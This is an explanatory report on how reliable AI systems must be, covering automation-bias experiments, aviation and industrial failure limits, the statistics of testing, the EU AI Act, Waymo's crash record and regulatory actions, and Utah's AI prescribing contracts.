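Recent experiments found little evidence that people dislike answers simply because they come from AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. Three other experiments, with 841 people and choices about money and romance, also found only limited evidence that people are averse to algorithms by default. Participants weighed keeping control against the benefits of delegating, and did so differently in the two settings. These results are compatible with the older finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, because that finding concerns reactions to errors rather than default aversion.

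Automation bias has carried over to chatbots more clearly. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult an AI assistant that had secretly been set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects were the same however often the assistant was right, it would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(15 + 25)). That threshold is low partly because people do badly on such puzzles without help. The management consultants who did worse with GPT-4 are an example of automation bias in professional work.

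Expressions of doubt from an AI can help people answer questions correctly, depending on the wording. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

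By default, the wording of an AI's answer may be a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' standard explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. This helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A warning attached to every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

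Higher stakes seem to make people less willing to choose an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms for consequential tasks, and Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues (2023) found that people rejected a more accurate algorithm more often when they imagined that an error would have serious consequences. If people were minimizing expected harm, higher stakes would make them more likely to choose the more accurate algorithm, unless its errors did more harm than a person's.

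There is less evidence that high stakes make people check an AI's answers properly once they are using it. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave them feedback, performance improved, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate than they would have been without one. The payments were small, and doctors and lawyers have far more to lose from a mistake than the participants did. But they also have less time per case and seldom find out immediately that an answer was wrong.

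## Error limits in regulations and safety standards

Some institutions set an error limit in advance, so that reliance on a machine does not depend on how its users react to its mistakes. The strictest of these limits come from aviation and heavy industry. Engineers developed them for pumps, sensors and control computers, and regulators are now working out how to apply them to AI.

### Failure limits in aviation

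US rules for large airliners tie the permitted frequency of a failure to its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on these rules, uses the following classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 |
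| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | about 1 in 1 billion |

A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no probability limit. The numbers are approximate guidance for engineers who calculate probabilities, so a catastrophic failure condition with a calculated probability of 3 in a billion could still pass.

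Each class of failure has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before, which in the insurer's calculation is equivalent to each class costing 100 times as much as the previous one. The insurer's threshold levelled off near the clerk's error rate, but there is no human error rate to compare a hydraulic pump with, so aviation limits can keep falling as failures become more severe.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal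 share of the total, or one per billion hours. This absolute threshold was therefore originally set relative to the accident record of the time. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe in service.

The rules define "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen during the operational life of all airplanes of one type. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 airplanes of one type for 60,000 hours each. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about six catastrophic failures.

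A low calculated probability of failure is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a calculation that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, gives these ranges:

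| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed only occasionally | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

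The required level depends on how much a safety function must reduce risk. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years and would cause an explosion if unchecked. If the plant can tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. If an independent relief valve already prevents nine in ten of these explosions, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 200 times, which is SIL 2. The standard leaves each industry to set the levels it needs and does not specify how often an explosion is tolerable.

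The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) caps the reliability that anyone may claim for a single system at one failure in 100,000 demands or one dangerous failure in a billion hours. IEC considers this the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. A designer who needs higher reliability has to combine independent systems.

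### Why learned models are different

Engineers can often calculate whether hardware meets such limits from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an airliner needs at least one of two control computers, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, such as an electrical surge, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. Designers therefore also have to look for shared causes of failure.

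This method never worked well for software, because software does not wear out. A programming mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions recur, called a systematic failure. The IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot estimate the probability of such failures. For complex systems, the FAA relies on development assurance, which means systematically checking requirements, designs and code as engineers produce them.

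A learned model makes development assurance harder too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) points out that a model's performance depends on its training data, and that engineers may be unable to specify its behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do with conventional software. A vision model that mistakes a taxiway for a runway in fog may have no broken part and no faulty line of code. Redundancy helps less than it does with hardware, because a second copy of the model would make the same mistake, and a different model trained on similar data might well make it too.

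The error rate also depends on the conditions in which the model works. Designers can restrict a model to a defined set of conditions, but Larwood and colleagues warn that a system may have trouble detecting when it is close to leaving them. They also say that confirming the conditions are properly defined is an open research problem.

Accuracy figures for AI are also hard to compare with limits on failures per hour. A model that interprets one camera image per second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so at 99.99% accuracy it makes a mistake about once every three hours. Most of these mistakes might be harmless because the next image corrects them. To compare the model with an aviation limit, engineers therefore need to know how often its mistakes would cause a dangerous failure of the whole system.

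### How much testing a limit requires

An alternative to calculating a model's error rate is to test the model and count its mistakes. Suppose it gets n independent cases right and none wrong. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The upper bound after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n. For example, 300 clean trials support a claim of an error rate under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1%.

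Each error in the test raises the number of trials required. Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% takes about 475 trials if the system makes one error and about 630 if it makes two. A system's true error rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of finishing the test without errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would complete 300 trials without one only 22% of the time, and a system with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

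| Limit | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 300 cases |
| 0.1% of cases | 3,000 cases |
| 1 in 10,000 demands (least strict end of SIL 4) | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (major failure) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours (hazardous failure) | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (catastrophic failure) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

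Testing is a practical way to check that a system meets an error limit of around 1%. An insurer could assemble the 300 claims with known answers needed for such a test in a few weeks. But a thousand airplanes would have to fly day and night for about 340 years to show that they meet the limit for catastrophic failures, and a carmaker that tried to prove a driverless car safe by mileage alone would have the same problem.

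Even these figures assume that the test cases are independent and have the same mix as the cases the system will handle in use, and that testers notice every error. If testers notice only four in five errors, 300 trials with no observed errors support only the claim that the error rate is under 1.25%. Changing the model can change its error rate, so strictly speaking, testing must start again after each update. Simulators can produce millions of cases quickly, but the results apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it.

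### What regulators accept instead of testing alone

Regulators combine several kinds of evidence when a limit is too strict to verify by testing. Aircraft designers calculate failure rates for hardware, follow development assurance processes for software, and design systems so that a single failure is survivable. Where the FAA cannot define realistic scenarios for a calculation, as with some emergency evacuation equipment, it requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations. For novel systems with little data, it accepts designs with extra safety margins, which manufacturers may be able to relax after collecting data from service.

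IEC lets manufacturers treat a function's failure target as met once they have satisfied all the standard's requirements. This is a convention, since following a process does not measure a failure rate. It is easier to defend for conventional aircraft systems, which have decades of service, than for learned models, which have no comparable record in safety-critical aviation.

EASA's first proposed rules for AI, published in November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised learning at two levels of autonomy (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it works with people and may make decisions or take actions under their oversight. In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance that extends to Level 3, where people have little or no chance to intervene in real time. The rules are unfinished.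 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A further proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, which implies that the existing failure limits still apply to the aircraft as a whole. For the model itself, EASA suggests that authorities ask where the training data came from, how the model performs in abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will detect if performance declines. None of its suggested questions mentions a maximum error rate.

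The evidence EASA wants also depends on whether anyone checks the AI tool's output. The tool may not need formal qualification if the aviation organisation fully and independently verifies everything it produces. Otherwise, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

A designer can also make a model's errors less dangerous by giving a pilot the chance to correct them. The FAA lets designers count a pilot's response as a safeguard if it requires no exceptional skill and leaves time for other duties. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors, so a safety case may depend on a human check without anyone having calculated how often it catches the model's errors. This is a weakness because people may not notice when a model is wrong, as with the radiologists who missed cancers after a sham AI missed them. EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is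 not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic.

### The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. These systems include those for certain uses in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that need an independent safety assessment, such as MRI scanners. "Accuracy" here means how well a system does the job it was designed for, rather than the share of its outputs that are correct.

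Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across uses as different as exam marking and medical scanning. The Act could in principle have set stricter limits for more serious harms, as aviation rules do, but its drafters would then have had to compare injuries with violations of fundamental rights.

These requirements do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to a National Law Review report from that month, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

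According to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the amendment removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the EU's Machinery Regulation. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

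In January 2026, European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU adopts it, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document accuracy, but not to specify how many errors are acceptable. They identify four choices that will remain with developers.

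**Choosing a measure.** Suppose two apps each examine 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 | 80 |
| Healthy people referred | 900 | 100 |
| Share of people classified correctly | 91.0% | 98.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| F1 score | 0.17 | 0.57 |

App A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. App B scores higher on the share of correct answers and on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true. App A finds 15 more melanomas but refers 800 more healthy people, so it is the better app only if a missed melanoma is more than 53 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A developer could build such a ratio into the measure, though some ethicists reject weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

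**Combining measures.** A single score is easy to compare with a threshold, but it can hide a serious weakness. App B, for example, has a higher F1 score but misses a fifth of melanomas. Reporting each measure separately exposes such weaknesses but requires a threshold for each one.

The test cases have to represent the people the system will be used on. If an app makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients, the test supports an error rate under 0.1% for patients like those in the sample as a whole. If only 30 of them have dark skin, it supports only an error rate under 10% for that group. The Act requires developers to document accuracy for particular groups, but a test set can include enough women and enough Black patients while containing very few Black women. Several photographs of the same patient also provide less evidence than the same number of photographs of different patients.

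The acceptable level of performance may be lower than that of humans today if the AI only decides which patients a doctor should see first, and higher if the people affected cannot easily challenge a decision. Developers also have to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. An AI that makes 8 mistakes in 1,000 test cases has a measured error rate of 0.8%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%, so whether it meets a 1% limit depends on which figure the developer uses.

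In most cases, developers can assess their own compliance, but they have to document and justify their measures. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

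## Driverless cars: the safety people demand and the safety achieved

Driving is a safety-critical task with good data on both how safe people say an AI must be and how safe a working system has been. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how safe a driverless car would have to be. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

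### The safety people say they require

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, report three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, 1,745 Americans said how safe a ride from a company such as Uber would have to be for them to accept it. Half imagined a self-driving car and half imagined a human driver. They answered on a scale from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

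The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. That demand makes sense if they rate themselves accurately, because someone who has a third of the usual number of accidents would have more in a car only 10% safer than the average driver. The 66% estimate could be accurate too, since a minority of dangerous drivers could cause most accidents and leave everyone else far below the average rate.

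The second study therefore asked 896 people to rank their own safety among US drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although only half of drivers can be in the safer half.

In the third study, 1,925 people recruited online required, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Half of the participants had first read that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Reading this lowered their average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They demanded less of human drivers as a result, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Overrating themselves is therefore probably not the main reason people demand so much of driverless cars, even though the two are correlated.

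These ranks are hard to compare with a crash record because converting "safer than 79% of drivers" into a crash rate requires knowing how crashes are distributed among drivers. People in the third study may also have demanded more safety because it took place in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

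*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018) describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu. The researchers showed the residents a series of traffic death rates and asked whether they would accept each one. Half judged the rates as risks of human driving and half as risks of self-driving cars. Comparing the two groups, the researchers concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75 to 80% fewer deaths.

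That ratio compares the two groups' answers with each other, not with the actual death rate. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars at a risk 350 times lower than the current global rate of traffic deaths. If the ratio of four or five also holds at that level of acceptance, half would accept human driving only if it were 70 to 90 times safer than it is. But people get into cars every day at the existing risk, so the comparison between the two groups is better evidence than the absolute figures, as in the medical surveys.

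Experts have disagreed just as widely. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the engineer Philip Koopman suggests a standard of ten times safer than the average human. He wants the large margin because estimates of a car's safety may be wrong, not because he thinks people deserve ten times more protection from machines. Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, would allow cars that are 10% safer, since people die while everyone waits for better ones.

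### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
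| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. With so few crashes, luck could have made the cars look somewhat safer or less safe than they are. A standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction in these crashes. For injury crashes of any severity, of which Waymo had about 183, the interval is about 79% to 85%.

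The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo's analysts include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

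They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human-driven cars travel 100 miles each and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits another car has the same record, and comparing it with "one crash in 200 miles" would make it look twice as dangerous.

Human drivers don't report every crash, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

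The age of the cars explains very little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers, even though Waymo's cars are new and well equipped and the human figures include old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out a study with Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

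Waymo's analysts also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow. The figures combine many versions of the software, so they describe the past fleet better than the latest update. Waymo's researchers did the analysis themselves, but they used public crash reports, published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data for others to check.

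The reduction in injury crashes also varies a lot between cities, mostly because human crash rates do. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. If a regulator required 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Waymo would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix, even though its injury crash rate is lower in Phoenix.

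Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo compared with 169 for human drivers. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether someone hits it from behind.

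### Why the record says little about deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The figure follows from the 3/n rule for error-free tests (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

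Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that the estimate requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it rises to about 580 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in their rate. It has had about three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, any number of which could have been fatal. The national death rate would predict about three deaths over the same distance, but it is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

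The count of fatal crashes can also include crashes in which Waymo may not have been at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that, according to police, a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis, but a death like this within them would count as a fatal crash for Waymo. When the expected number of deaths is three, one such crash can change the conclusion.

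The distance needed also grows with the standard:

| Standard | Reduction in deaths | Miles without a death needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | none | 275 million |
| 10% safer | 10% | 305 million |
| Four to five times as safe (Liu and colleagues) | 75–80% | 1.1 to 1.4 billion |
| Ten times as safe (Koopman) | 90% | 2.75 billion |

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need at least four more years to reach 1.1 billion miles, and longer if anyone died. In 2016 it seemed likely to take decades or centuries. The time is shorter only because Waymo put thousands of cars on the road before anyone knew their death rate. Shariff and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since test fleets alone are too small to produce the evidence.

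Serious injuries are the best available substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. A system that has 95% fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too, unless it has a fault that rarely causes a crash but is deadly when it does. Waymo's researchers also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulations were.

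Waymo's injury record already meets most of the demands people stated. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes is larger than the 66% margin by which the median American in Shariff's first study claimed to beat the average driver. It is also slightly above the 75 to 80% reduction that Liu and colleagues proposed for deaths. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes exceeds Koopman's 90%, although the confidence interval extends down to 85%.

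The match is weaker for minor accidents, which the American respondents' scale also covered. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that after 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes of any severity was only 55% below the human rate.

### What riders accept

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from Waymo's waiting list rode between February and August 2026, before Waymo opened the service to everyone. Waymo's record implies that a car on a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being in a crash that injures someone. Riders evidently tolerate at least as much risk as they believe they are taking, but few probably know this figure.

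The early riders got into driverless cars before Waymo had driven far enough for a precise comparison with human drivers, so they cannot have been waiting for proof of a 75% reduction in deaths. Perhaps they trusted the company or the regulator, or were curious. In Shariff's second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one person said this about a human driver. A small group of enthusiasts is enough to fill a new taxi service, so growing ridership does not show that the 89% who rejected a slightly safer car have changed their minds.

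Riders also decide only for themselves whether a driverless car is safe enough. A cyclist who shares the street with a Waymo never agreed to its error rate and has to rely on regulators to limit it.

### How regulators respond to failures

California requires manufacturers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy their cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). This is very little evidence about crashes, because a car that completed 50,000 miles without injuring anyone could still have an injury crash rate of 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The state must therefore rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and on its power to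 restrict or withdraw a permit later.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024.

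A human driver might also have hit the pedestrian, but would probably have realised that someone was under the car. The DMV responded to the car's failure to recognise this and to Cruise's lack of candour, neither of which is measured by a crash rate. We therefore cannot infer from Cruise's closure how many crashes per million miles the DMV would have tolerated.

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 injured no one. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered closed work zones, filed a recall report in June and later resumed service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on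 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere.

The company issued two recalls that month, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned a failure to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision.

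The 95% reduction in serious crashes covers only surface streets, so it is a weak basis for calling the ban harsh. Waymo had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. There is also no obvious human baseline for entering closed lanes, because police crash records would not show how often human drivers do so without hitting anything. A car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several workers, and the mistake had recurred after an attempted fix. Three cars also made the mistake at the same place on the same day, an example of one fault repeating across a fleet.

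The DMV restricted the conditions in which Waymo could operate but let its cars keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they reliably handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter mentions no numerical target for this.

Federal regulators are also checking whether an earlier fix worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The recall filing reported no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the recall in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the corrected software was in place.

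### The careful and competent driver

British law has a standard that covers both crash rates and mistakes of this kind. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from existing traffic law, under which driving is careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do.

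The British standard of a careful driver is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Science News attributes 29% of fatal accidents to drunk driving and 10% to distraction. If careful drivers had none of these accidents, and drunk and distracted driving made up only a small share of all miles, careful drivers' rate of fatal accidents would be 29 to 39% below average, depending on how many of the accidents involved both causes. A car that was 10% safer than the average driver would then fall well short of the British standard.

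Nobody can measure the gap precisely, because there are no good records of how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. In its own tests, Waymo similarly compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the hazard, but for the same reason it cannot turn this model into a crash rate. The British standard is therefore easier to apply to a particular manoeuvre, by asking what a good driver would have done, than to a fleet's statistics.

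A fleet could meet the standard on average and still do things no careful driver would. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is far larger than the estimated gap between average and careful drivers. But a careful and competent driver stops for a school bus with flashing lights, and someone who repeatedly drove past one could not argue in court that they had injured few people.

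## Medicine: agreed thresholds and measured results

Medical AI is judged against a competent physician, much as self-driving cars are judged against a careful and competent driver. Utah's contracts with AI companies set out how often doctors must agree with an AI's prescribing decisions before they stop checking every one and let it prescribe on its own. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the field consents. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

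### Utah's prescribing contracts

Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and physicians must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and must agree more than 99% of the time. After that, they check a random sample each month. A stricter threshold for the second stage makes sense, because a mistake at that stage can reach the patient before anyone reviews it.

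These thresholds apply to a task that the state has already made easier by restricting it. Legion's AI may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

Utah has similar contracts with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription for it.

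| | Legion | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew psychiatric drugs | Renew common drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Physicians review everything before release | First 250 requests | First 250 patients (since changed) | First stage, two physicians per case |
| Agreement needed to move on | Over 98% | No figure in the contract | At least 95% |
| Physicians review after release | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Next 1,000 patients | Weekly reviews |
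| Long-term checks | Monthly random sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy specifies how much review the company's AI gets but sets no minimum level of performance. Part 3C of Schedule B, the contract's safety plan, lists the rate of agreement with physicians among its benchmarks without saying how high it must be.

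Nolla's 95% threshold is less lenient than it looks for an AI that starts treatments instead of continuing them, because the AI can choose only from low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, and a poor choice is usually easy to reverse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a second condition, which is that the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to block the request or hand the patient over. Nolla's AI is therefore allowed to disagree with doctors sometimes about treatment but never about who is safe to treat, much as aviation rules set stricter limits for worse failures.

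A clean record on hard stops is weaker evidence than the total number of patients suggests, because only patients who have a hard stop test whether the AI catches them. If 30 of Nolla's first few hundred patients had one and the AI caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10% under the 3/n rule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a first stage of only 100 patients, although the office says a company must show agreement across "hundreds of cases" before moving on.

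### Doctronic's first five months

Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026, and the state published results for the first five months in May. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal before release. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals and 69% of the refusals. For every 1,000 requests, those rates work out as follows:

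| AI's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |

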